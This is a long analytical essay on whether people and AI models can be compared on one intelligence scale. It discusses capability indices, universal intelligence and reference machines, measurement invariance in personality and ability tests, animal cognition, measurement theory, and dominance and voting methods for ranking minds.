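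The lab's method assumes that every benchmark has the same difficulty and slope for people as for AI. In measurement invariance terms, it treats every benchmark as an anchor item. There are too few human scores to check this assumption, since most groups have only two to four. The top performers' 4.53 comes from two results by different people, one a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the other the best player on GeoBench.

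The same group tried again in late August 2026. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) reports that one index cannot reproduce both orderings, because most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and near chance on expert science questions, whereas many AI models do the opposite. The group therefore estimated four separate abilities for each test-taker. The best AI models ranked above every human group in scientific knowledge, though the group thought this showed breadth of recall more than skill at doing science. In abstract reasoning, six of ten runs of the analysis put the best models above the average human, and the other four put them below. Both solutions fitted the scores equally well. The leading models have gained about ten points on the ECI since then, so they may now be above the average human in abstract reasoning, but it would still be unclear where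 people belong on the scale.

To include people properly, researchers would need the same people to take both easy and hard benchmarks. The lab asks for experts to take the easy ones and average people to take the hard ones. With enough participants, researchers could estimate each benchmark's difficulty for people separately from its difficulty for AI, and see how many benchmarks had the same relative difficulty for both. Those benchmarks could serve as anchors if there were enough of them.

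### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoid this problem by defining intelligence without reference to human tests. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they describe it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

- **π** is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
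- **μ** is an environment, meaning a computable process that answers each action with an observation and a reward. A game of chess or a maze could be one.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter consider only environments where the total cannot exceed 1.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
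- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

A person is also an agent in this sense, so the formula ranks people and AI systems together by definition. Their scores in different environments don't have to correlate, because universal intelligence is a weighted average of those scores. An agent that excelled in half of all environments and failed in the rest would still have a single score. The ECI does require correlation, because it infers one capability from many results. Measurement invariance is therefore not an obstacle for universal intelligence, but the ranking depends on how the environments are weighted.

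Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this justification. The weights fall very quickly as the description of an environment gets longer. An environment that takes 30 bits to describe counts about a million times less than one that takes 10 bits, and it is not obvious that success in the 30-bit environment matters a million times less. A defender could answer that a short program can produce a rich world, as a few physical laws can, so simple environments need not be trivial.

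### The choice of reference machine

Complexity also depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Suppose a number puzzle takes 10 bits to describe on one machine and a maze takes 13. The three-bit difference gives the puzzle eight times the weight of the maze. If an AI earns a reward of 0.9 on the puzzle and 0.3 in the maze, and a person earns 0.6 and 0.9, the AI leads by 7.5 to 5.7 (counting the maze's weight as 1). On a machine where the two lengths are swapped, the ranking reverses and the person leads by 7.8 to 3.3.

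Any general-purpose machine can run another machine's programs through a translator, so the two measures of complexity never differ by more than the translator's length. Computer scientists often ignore differences of this kind, but the formula puts complexity in an exponent, so a translator of 100 bits would allow an environment's weight to differ by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that the choice of reference machine can bring any computable agent's score as close to the maximum as we like. For an agent that always presses the same button, for example, we can design a machine on which the shortest programs produce environments that keep rewarding an agent as long as it presses that button, but never reward it again once it does anything else. These environments get almost all the weight, so the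 button-presser scores close to the maximum and an agent that explores does badly. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped create, is entirely subjective.

"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that dominance can't rank agents either. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Across all computable environments, no agent dominates another, because whenever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards the first agent's choice and punishes the second's. Even an excellent agent would therefore do worse in some environment than an agent that only presses one button.

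One reply is that nobody would choose such a machine, because it has a particular agent's behaviour built into it, and a reasonable machine would have a small, general set of instructions. If an AI beat people by a wide margin on every reasonable machine, the theorem would give us little reason to doubt the ranking. The reply is weaker when the AI has a jagged profile, because two equally reasonable machines could then give different rankings, as the example of the puzzle and the maze shows.

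We could also agree on one reference machine by convention, as people once agreed on the length of the metre, and everyone would then calculate the same ranking. But a different reference machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent, whereas a different definition of the metre never changes which of two tables is longer. A third option, which Genewein and colleagues allow, is to limit the environments to tasks people care about, but this brings back the choice of weights that universal intelligence was meant to avoid.

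No program can calculate K exactly for every environment, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. Their prototype samples short random programs as environments, and they used it to compare several simple artificial agents.

Before people could take such a test, researchers would have to agree on a machine, or show that the ranking stayed the same across many machines. They would also need to run people through a large sample of environments under the same conditions as the AI. Most of these environments would look like streams of meaningless symbols, with rewards that followed hidden rules. Unlike a program, a person would get tired. They could also make little use of what they know about the world. The result would be a fair estimate of the quantity in the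 formula, but it might be little help in judging who is better at law or engineering.

### The argument from prediction

The practical argument does not require agreement on what intelligence is. People used thermometers for a long time before physicists could explain temperature. Psychologists still disagree about what causes the general factor, but IQ scores predict school results and job performance moderately well, as even *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* accepts. Epoch AI likewise says it is confident that the ECI tracks a single underlying factor, but admits that the factor is hard to interpret.

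The best evidence for this view comes from a test on data that the index had not used. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with known time horizons to fit the relationship between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, then predicted the rest. The predictions had an R² of 0.85. Predictions from GPQA Diamond scores alone reached 0.75, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. A few benchmarks did better than the combined index, but on far fewer models.

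This also gives the ECI an indirect link to people. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. METR's estimate for GPT-5 was about 2.3 hours, so if the rule still held at a score of 174, Claude Fable 5.2 would have a time horizon of about 64 hours. That would measure how long a job the model can do, in human working time, but it would not place the people who do such jobs on the index.

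Performance on ordinary work is harder to predict. Hong tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The ECI could still be right about which models do such work better. But the index does not include people, so no score marks the level at which a model should match an employee.

The practical argument covers people only if a given score predicts the same performance for a person as for an AI. Suppose a group of accountants and an AI model both scored 150, but the accountants then completed 80% of a new set of bookkeeping jobs while the AI completed 40%. The score might predict performance well within each group, but using it to compare them would be misleading. Psychologists call this differential prediction. A reader of the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's post raised a similar objection,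 pointing out that average people and experts are still employable even where AI models have overtaken them on the lab's scale. The lab replied that its results covered only closed-ended benchmark tasks.

In *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a version of the analysis with four abilities predicted left-out scores much better than a version that summarized ability with a single number. The difference was about 1,000 points of log predictive score, with a standard error of 33. Most of those scores came from AI models, however, so much of the improvement may reflect differences among AI systems rather than between AI and people.

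To test directly whether one index can rank people and AI models together, researchers could give both groups the same benchmarks, place them on the index, and then give them new tasks that were not used to build it. If the same line related index scores to results on the new tasks for both groups, that would justify ranking them together, at least for tasks of that kind. The two groups' scores would have to overlap, as in any check of invariance.

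## The view that human tests do not measure the same thing in AI

Ranking people and AI models on one scale assumes that a test score means the same thing for both. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) reject that assumption in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. They compare giving a language model an intelligence test to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. A language model will likewise get a score on almost any human test, but they argue that the score doesn't mean what it would for a person unless researchers show that the test works the same way for AI.

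### How a test gets its meaning

Psychologists design a test for a particular group of people. For a personality test, they might start from the Big Five model, which describes people by their open-mindedness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They write items that should reflect each trait in, say, English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. They then give the items to a sample of those adults, estimate how strongly each item is related to each trait (its loadings), replace items that work badly and try again. They score individuals only after this, and use the scores to predict how people from the same group will behave.

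Sühr and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong when a language model takes the finished test. In population mismatch, the model does not belong to the group whose answers the psychologists analysed, so the loadings they found may be wrong for it, much as a university entrance exam is unsuitable for young children. In construct mismatch, the trait itself may not exist in AI or may take a different form. Human traits summarise regularities in human behaviour, which depend on having a body and living among other people. Anxiety might mean nothing in a language model, and language models might differ from one another in traits that do not apply to people.

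Researchers could fix population mismatch by giving the test to many AI models and estimating new loadings, as they do when adapting a test for another country. New loadings would not fix construct mismatch, because they would describe a trait that AI may not have. Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a language model has no personality. Researchers can only check whether the model of personality developed for humans explains a language model's answers as well as it explains people's.

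### The Big Five experiments

In 2023, Sühr and colleagues ran that check on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They began with a 50-item test that includes items with opposite meanings, such as being introverted and being extraverted. To measure each model's tendency to agree with everything, they reversed the scores on the items worded the opposite way, then subtracted the average of those reversed scores from the average score on the other items. A consistent respondent gets about zero, and one who strongly agrees with every item gets 4.

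About a million people had taken the test online, and their average was close to zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5, a score that fewer than one person in 200 would reach. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people, so its result was unusual but not statistically significant.

The researchers then asked each model to answer a 60-item test, the BFI-2, as 100 different characters, such as a vegan with a marketing job who practised yoga every day. When people take this test, their answers to the items for each trait vary together, so the items form five clear groups. None of the three models produced these groups, whether it answered each item in a new conversation or all of them in one.

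The human data also fell short of the usual standard for model fit, a CFI of at least 0.95, which makes that standard an awkward way to judge the AI result. A model with one factor for each trait reached only 0.79 for people and 0.78 for GPT-4. When the researchers split each trait into three narrower parts, as the test's designers had intended, the fit rose to 0.90 for people but fell to 0.55 for GPT-4. Adding a factor for the tendency to agree brought the human data close to the standard or above it, but the researchers could not fit the same model to any of the AI data. Without an acceptable model for the AI answers, they had no basis for a multi-group invariance test.

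Checking only Cronbach's alpha, a common index of how consistently the items on a scale vary together, would not have revealed the problem. Alpha was 0.94 for Llama 2 when it answered in a single conversation, compared with 0.87 for people, and many researchers would take a value that high as a sign of a reliable test.

Sühr and colleagues later illustrated the difference with one item, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should reflect open-mindedness. They compared published loadings from 470 people with loadings from 100 runs of GPT-4, this time without characters.

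| Trait | Loading among people | Loading in GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Agreeableness | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains. Open-mindedness explains 36% of the variation in people's answers but only about 6% in GPT-4's. The researchers also had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer to each of them every time.

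This example is weaker than it looks. The Big Five describe how people differ from one another, and 100 runs of GPT-4 are more like one person taking the test 100 times. There is no reason to expect one person's small changes of mind to follow the five traits. Asking GPT-4 to play 100 characters produces more variation, but it tests how well GPT-4 imitates differences between people. Neither method shows how AI models differ from one another. The models tested also date from 2023, and the researchers acknowledged that others might behave differently.

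The best reply is that anyone who treats a model's score as a measure of personality must say which population the score belongs to, and Sühr and colleagues did not find the human structure in any population they tried. They also cite a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues, in which language models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality did not match their performance on related tasks.

Other researchers have reported that language models get average personality scores similar to people's. A program can get such scores without having a personality. If half the items for a trait are worded the opposite way, a program that answers "agree strongly" to everything scores 5 on half the items and, after reversal, 1 on the others, for an average of 3. Human averages on the five traits range from 2.89 to 3.66 in one reference sample, so the program would look like a fairly ordinary person. A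 different average would not refute the claim that a model has a personality either, because a defender could say that its personality differs from people's.

### Tests with right answers

Unlike personality tests, intelligence tests have right answers. A program that always picks the second of four options will get about 25% on an ability test, so its score will not look like an average person's. If an AI gets 90% on an exam where people average 60%, a habit of agreeing cannot be the reason. The personality results are therefore poor evidence about ability tests.

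A supporter of Sühr and colleagues can reply that people rarely care about the exam questions themselves. We give law graduates a bar exam because people who pass it also tend to have other abilities a lawyer needs, such as knowing to cite only real cases. AI models have passed the exam, yet a US judge sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI had invented. The models did answer exam questions correctly, but an employer who inferred that they also had those other abilities would have been misled.

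Training can also raise a test score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of academic knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A model that gained 10 percentage points on law and lost 50 on chemistry would still raise its average. Sühr and colleagues think it would be absurd to say that extra training on legal questions had made a model more generally intelligent, and conclude that researchers cannot assume invariance even between two language models.

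This reply gives a good reason to check ability tests, but it does not show that they fail the check. For that, researchers need to analyse the ability scores of many different AI models.

### A scoring fault in a study of ability tests

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, claims to have shown that ability tests do fail. The tests followed the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which sorts human cognitive abilities into broad and narrow kinds under a general factor. Reddy scored 1,800 answers from AI models in two ways. Exact matching gave credit only if the answer was identical to the expected one, while an AI judge gave credit if the answer contained the right idea. The results for GPT-5 were typical:

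| Ability | Score from the AI judge | Score from exact matching |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in new situations | 84% | 56% |
| Learned knowledge | 48% | 100% |
| Quantitative reasoning | 97% | 28% |
| Reading and writing | 76% | 10% |

Across all the answers, the scores from exact matching and from the judge had a correlation of only 0.175. Reddy attributes this disagreement to the language models' tendency to give long answers. If the expected answer is "Paris", a full sentence about Paris gets no credit from exact matching but full credit from the judge. Reddy concludes that human models of intelligence are fundamentally incompatible with language models.

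That explanation fits three of the four rows, but the learned knowledge row shows the reverse. Every model scored 100% from exact matching and between 25% and 62% from the judge. An answer identical to the expected one must contain the right idea, so a competent judge should have accepted all of them. The most likely cause is a scoring fault, such as a program that marked every answer correct. Reddy calculates that eight models would almost never get perfect scores by chance, but this rules out only guessing, not a fault that affected all eight.

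The same fault would also explain much of why the correlation was low, since the knowledge questions got the highest scores from one method and the lowest from the other. The correlation was 0.685 for reasoning questions alone. The study's IQ scores are no more trustworthy. Claude 3 Opus got an IQ of 85 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 121, although the judge rated Claude 3 Opus higher on all four abilities.

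A defender of the study could fairly cite the long answers as evidence that human scoring rules do not suit language models. But an examiner can fix this by accepting "The capital is Paris" as correct. Marking that answer wrong does not show that the model lacks the ability, or that the ability has a different structure in AI.

### Comparisons between animal species

Psychologists who study animals have argued for decades about when a difference in test scores is a difference in intelligence. In the 1980s, Euan Macphail proposed that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence. According to *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021), other researchers mostly rejected the idea, and two called it an epitaph for their field. But Macphail's reasoning was hard to dismiss. One species may do better than another on a test because it sees the test objects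 more clearly, wants the food more or can move in the way the test requires. Macphail called such influences contextual variables.

*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) describes how much attention and test format can affect animals' test results. Among marmosets and their relatives, females did better than males at solving problems, but the males were less interested in food and spent more time watching for danger. The difference disappeared when researchers took account of attention to the task. Test format can also affect motivation. If a monkey has to remember which of two places contains food, it can guess and still be rewarded half the time, so it has little reason to try. Using more places gives a better estimate of its memory.

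Macphail's argument becomes impossible to refute when taken to its limit. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* points out that researchers may never be sure they have made the conditions right for every species, so a defender of the argument can always blame some remaining difference. Similarly, a critic could attribute any AI result to the prompt or the answer format. The argument is useful when a critic names a particular variable and predicts what will happen when testers change it, as the marmoset researchers did.

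Macphail's variables mostly explain why an able animal might fail. An AI's successes need just as much checking, because the answers may have been in its training data. Animal researchers reduce differences in background with a test called reversal learning. They first train every animal to the same standard on a simple choice, then switch which option earns the reward and measure how quickly each one adapts. Sühr and colleagues similarly suggest training all AI models on the test task before comparing them.

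Later research has found some evidence for general intelligence in animals. A single factor typically explains 30% to 40% of the variation between mice on sets of learning tasks, and about 40% of the variation between people on intelligence tests. Burkart and colleagues distinguish this factor, *g*, which describes differences within a species, from *G*, which describes differences between species. In an analysis of 62 primate species, one *G* factor explained 65% of the variation in behaviours such as tool use and innovation, and species with larger brains tended to score higher. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (Bastos and Taylor, 2020) likewise concludes from research on birds that species do differ in intelligence.

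Every species could have its own *g* without any *G* that ranks them all, just as people and AI models could each have a general factor without sharing one. The closest animal parallel to comparing people with AI is a study in which researchers gave the same 15 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children. The chimpanzees' scores formed two factors, one for spatial tasks and one that mixed physical and social tasks. The children's scores formed three, with separate factors for spatial, physical and social tasks. This difference in the general pattern of abilities is a failure of configural invariance. A later study of 99 chimpanzees with 13 similar tasks did find a general factor, so the chimpanzee pattern is uncertain.

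Even so, the researchers could say that the children and chimpanzees did about equally well on tasks involving objects and space, and that the children did better on social tasks.

Critics doubt that a general factor in animals is a mental ability. *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (Shuker, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) calls general intelligence a statistical abstraction that does not justify conclusions about how minds work. Burkart and colleagues agree that the factor needs independent support. They propose checking, for example, whether animals with high scores are also better at applying a solution from one kind of problem to another. That would be a good test for AI models too, because it would show whether the score is related to anything beyond the original tasks.

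### Whether intelligence is a quantity

Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, argues that psychologists have never shown that intelligence is a quantity. This more radical objection applies even if only people take the test.

The levels of a quantity add up. A length of three metres consists of one metre and two metres, which we can check by laying rods end to end. We can't combine temperatures this way, but physicists have indirect evidence that temperature is a quantity. Michell thinks psychologists also need evidence, direct or indirect, that intelligence is a quantity. Charles Spearman, who proposed the general factor in 1904, tested how many abilities lay behind people's scores but not whether those abilities were quantities.

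The Mohs scale of mineral hardness shows that equal steps on a scale can represent unequal differences in what it measures. It ranks ten minerals from talc, at 1, to diamond, at 10, by which can scratch which. Topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, but instruments that measure hardness in other ways put corundum at about twice the hardness of topaz, and diamond at about four times that of corundum.

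Treating ranks as amounts can therefore give the wrong answer. Talc (1) and diamond (10) have an average Mohs number of 5.5, while apatite (5) and quartz (7) average 6, which suggests that the second pair is harder. But when hardness is measured with an instrument, the first pair has a far higher average, because diamond is so much harder than the other three. Intelligence has no agreed instrument like this to show how far apart the ranks are, or whether they correspond to an amount at all.

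Michell blames the neglect of this question partly on Stevens, who defined measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to a rule. Michell found 44 psychology books in a university library that defined measurement. Of these, 39 used a version of Stevens's definition, and none gave the physicists' definition, the ratio of an amount to a unit. Shalizi notes in a review of Michell's book *Measurement in Psychology* that a social security number would be a measurement of a person by Stevens's definition.

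Supporters of the Rasch model have an answer. *Scientific Measurement*, an essay in its defence, argues that the model tests whether one variable dominates people's answers, instead of assuming it. That is true, and many sets of questions fail the test. But passing it does not settle the spacing, because we can write the same model in two ways:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b)) = A ÷ (A + D), where A = e^θ and D = e^b

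Three test-takers with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 in the first version have abilities of about 1, 2.7 and 7.4 in the second, so the steps between them are equal in the first version but very unequal in the second. Both versions predict exactly the same answers, so no set of answers could show which version gives the true amounts.

Michell claims only that psychologists have not tested whether intelligence is a quantity, not that he has shown it isn't one. The theory of conjoint measurement, which Luce and Tukey published in 1964, offers indirect tests. One of its simplest conditions is that a task that is easier than another for one test-taker must be easier for all of them. This must hold if success depends on ability and difficulty added together, as in the Rasch model. Abstract puzzles and expert science questions break this rule, because their order of difficulty for people is reversed for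 many AI models. One additive quantity cannot explain both orders, though two separate abilities might.

Michell's objection is strongest against claims about how far AI is ahead, because the claim that an AI is better than a person at algebra requires only that their abilities can be ranked.

### Comparing performance without a trait

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop new tests based on traits that suit AI. Such tests might compare AI models well, but they could show whether an AI exceeds a person only if people also had some of those traits. Researchers would also need a population of AI models to calibrate the tests on. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are variants of the same few, and new ones appear so quickly that a representative sample would soon be out of date.

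One can also compare people and AI without measuring a trait. Suppose an accounting firm picks 400 tax returns at random from its files, and an AI completes 90% of them correctly while the staff complete 80%. The standard errors are about 1.5 and 2 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Because the sample is random, the firm needs no theory of intelligence to conclude that the AI is better at returns like those in its files. Measurement invariance does not matter either, since the firm wants to know only how many returns are correct.

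Sühr and colleagues accept comparisons of this kind and defend benchmarks for ranking AI models. When researchers recreated the test images for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed much the same. However, such rankings are stable only when the models have learned from the same data. People and AI models learn from different data, so an AI that beats people on one task may lose to them on a similar-looking one. The firm's result might not hold for a new kind of client or after a change in tax law.

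The method also depends on having a set of tasks to sample from. A firm can sample from its files and a hospital from its scans, but nobody has a list of all the tasks that require intelligence. To claim that an AI exceeds human intelligence in general, someone must either choose a set of tasks to represent intelligence or infer a trait from performance on the tasks they have.

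## The view that minds can only be compared skill by skill

Supporters of this view treat intelligence as a collection of abilities, with no single ranking of all minds. They think we can compare a person and an AI at algebra or at planning a journey, but can say which is more intelligent only if one is at least as good at every ability and better at some.

Dominance is a partial order, which means it ranks some pairs and leaves the rest unranked. Box sizes work similarly. A box that is longer, wider and taller than another is bigger. But if one box is long and thin and the other is short and wide, we can't say which is bigger until we know whether we care about volume or about fitting the box through a door.

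Being unranked is different from being equal. In the four-skill example from the start, the AI leads the person by 35 points on factual recall and mathematics, but trails by 20 on planning and by 40 on keeping track of objects. If the AI gained one point on every skill, the two would still be unranked. If they had been equal on every skill, the same gain would have put the AI ahead.

### Kevin Kelly's essay and a reply

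Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, argued for this view in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website The Technium. He called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension. If it were, he argued, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla, and there is no scientific evidence of such a ranking. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but its other abilities are weak compared with ours. The general factor in the analysis of 62 primate species, which Burkart and colleagues cite in their review, is some evidence against Kelly, although primates are much more like one another than an octopus is like a gorilla.

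Computer scientist Ed Felten argued in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* that "smarter" would still have meaning if intelligence had many dimensions, though he had no firm view on whether it does. Playing center field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major league center fielder is far better at it than Felten because they beat him at every one of them. He expected machines to overtake people in the same way, in one dimension after another.

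Felten is right about the logic, since having many dimensions doesn't prevent one mind from leading on all of them. Kelly also predicted that no single AI would do everything better than people, because any design involves trade-offs and a general-purpose mind cannot match specialised ones. Kelly may be right about the trade-offs, but an AI doesn't have to beat specialised machines to exceed people. It could lose to a chess program at chess and to a calculator at arithmetic, and still beat every person at both.

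### The dispute over general intelligence

In December 2025, two prominent AI researchers argued in public about whether general intelligence exists, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its generality is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, which people are bad at because they don't have enough memory to search through many possible moves.

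Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so it could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess.

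Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors responded in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, its memory, time and attention are limited, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They point out that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since writing a program that plays much better is not particularly difficult. In their view, people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

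The two sides are mostly describing different things, because Hassabis sets aside the practical limits on what a brain can learn and Goldfeder and colleagues include them. We could not use generality in Hassabis's sense to rank people and AI, because he attributes it to both. To rank them, we would need to know how well each performs with limited time and memory.

Someone can reject the idea of general intelligence and still expect AI to exceed human intelligence. LeCun's position, for example, still allows machines to be ranked above people if they are better in every domain. A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as predicting that machines will eventually surpass people "in all domains where humans are intelligent". Goldfeder and colleagues also propose aiming for an AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do.

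### How often one mind dominates another

If one mind nearly always dominated the other, a partial order would be almost as useful as a full ranking. We can calculate how often this happens in a simple case. Suppose two minds have k unrelated abilities, with no ties, and each mind is equally likely to lead on any of them. The first mind leads on all k with probability (1/2)^k, and so does the second. The chance that one dominates the other is therefore

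2 × (1/2)^k = 2^(1−k)

Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) derive the same formula for choosing between designs that have to meet several criteria, in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* If abilities vary independently, the chance that one of two randomly chosen minds is better than the other at every ability is 1 in 2 with two abilities and 1 in 512 with ten.

Abilities are usually related, however. If a mind that is good at one thing tends to be good at others, its leads will tend to occur together. Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, give a formula that covers this case if abilities follow a normal distribution and every pair has the same correlation ρ. Doubling it, because either mind could be the one that leads, gives

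chance of dominance = 2 × E[Φ(Z√(ρ/(1−ρ)))^k]

Here Z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, Φ(x) is the share of that distribution below x, and E means the average over all possible draws. The formula gives these chances:

| Correlation between abilities | 2 abilities | 10 abilities | 100 abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.2% | almost 0% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 18% | 2% |
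| 0.75 | 77% | 40% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 61% | 41% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The dispute between Kelly and defenders of a single scale is therefore partly about how strongly abilities are correlated. If they were almost perfectly correlated, most pairs of minds could be ranked, and it would hardly matter whether we called intelligence one thing or many.

But the table assumes that both minds come from the same population, with the same average for each ability. Suppose AI systems lead people by an average of three standard deviations at recall and trail by two at keeping track of objects. Even if the two abilities were perfectly correlated within each group, neither a typical AI nor a typical person would be better at both. An AI would have to be more than two standard deviations above the AI average to beat a typical person at both. High correlations within each group, including any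 found among AI models, therefore don't guarantee that we can rank an AI against a person.

A large lead makes dominance more likely, but it may not be enough if there are many skills. An AI with a 99% chance of beating a particular person at each of ten unrelated skills has a 90% chance of beating them at all ten. With 100 such skills, the chance falls to 37%.

### Which weights favour which mind

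When neither mind dominates the other, we have to choose weights for the skills to rank them. In the four-skill example, let w be the share of the weight on recall and mathematics together. These two skills add 35w to the AI's lead. The other two reduce it by between 20(1 − w) and 40(1 − w), depending on how we divide the remaining weight between them.

- If w is above 53%, the AI is ahead however the remaining weight is divided, because 35w is greater than 40(1 − w).
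- If w is below 36%, the person is always ahead, because 35w is less than 20(1 − w).
- Between 36% and 53%, the result depends on how much of the remaining weight goes to planning and how much to keeping track of objects.

Equal weights make w 50%, so the AI's 2.5-point lead under equal weights falls in the disputed range.

A middle option between requiring dominance and picking one set of weights is to call a comparison settled when every reasonable weighting gives the same answer. Suppose a later version of the AI scores 60 on both planning and keeping track of objects. The person still leads on those skills, by 5 and 10 points, so neither dominates. But the AI is now ahead under every weighting that gives recall and mathematics at least a quarter of the total. Anyone who thinks a reasonable measure must give them that much weight can conclude that the AI exceeds the person, without defending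 exact weights.

This option ranks more pairs when we accept fewer weightings as reasonable. If we accept all of them, it is the same as dominance, and if we accept only one, it is an ordinary composite score. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) uses a related method to compare machine-learning programs. The method ranks more pairs than dominance does but leaves a pair unranked when the evidence doesn't clearly favour either program.

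Reasonable weights could come from the work people want done. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees in six occupational domains how much each of 18 cognitive capabilities mattered for their tasks. The answers converged on a shared core of capabilities, which suggests that the range of reasonable weights for office work may be fairly narrow. But Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their suitability scores don't measure whether an AI meets the minimum a task demands. For example, a driver who knows every traffic law but can barely see the road might still get a good average score.

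### Combining skills by voting

Another way to avoid choosing weights is to count each skill as one vote for the mind that is better at it. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences, to benchmarks made up of several tasks. It treats the tasks as voters and the AI models as candidates.

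Voting works well enough between one AI and one person, but it can break down with three or more candidates. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, compared three models on a test of formal logic by accuracy, speed and answer length, counting shorter answers as better. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. Each model therefore lost to another by two votes to one, and there was no winner. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

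The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can fix this problem completely. With three or more candidates, no method based only on rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking for every possible pattern of votes.
- It ranks A above B if every voter does.
- No single voter always decides the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how voters rank those two.

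Many benchmarks fail the last condition because they rank models by how often they beat other models. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks, in which two of three models are tied with 10 wins each. When a fourth model is added, the first model beats it on six tasks and the second beats it on all nine. The second now leads by 19 wins to 16, although neither model has changed. If the first had been a person, whether AI exceeded that person would have depended on which other AI was in the comparison.

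Averaging scores avoids Arrow's theorem because it uses how far one system beats another on each task, but it requires a point on one task to be worth as much as a point on another. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual average as following "unspoken utilitarian principles", since it adds up scores much as a utilitarian adds up people's welfare.

Zhang and Hardt also measured how much rankings based on averages depend on the weight given to each task. They calculated the effect of replacing some of a task's correct answers with random labels, which shrinks every gap between models on that task by the same proportion and so has the same effect as giving the task less weight. They then searched for the combination of replacements that changed the ranking most. On OpenLLM, a leaderboard with six very different tasks, this reversed the order of 54% of the pairs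 among the top 100 models. When no task could lose more than half its weight, it reversed 13%.

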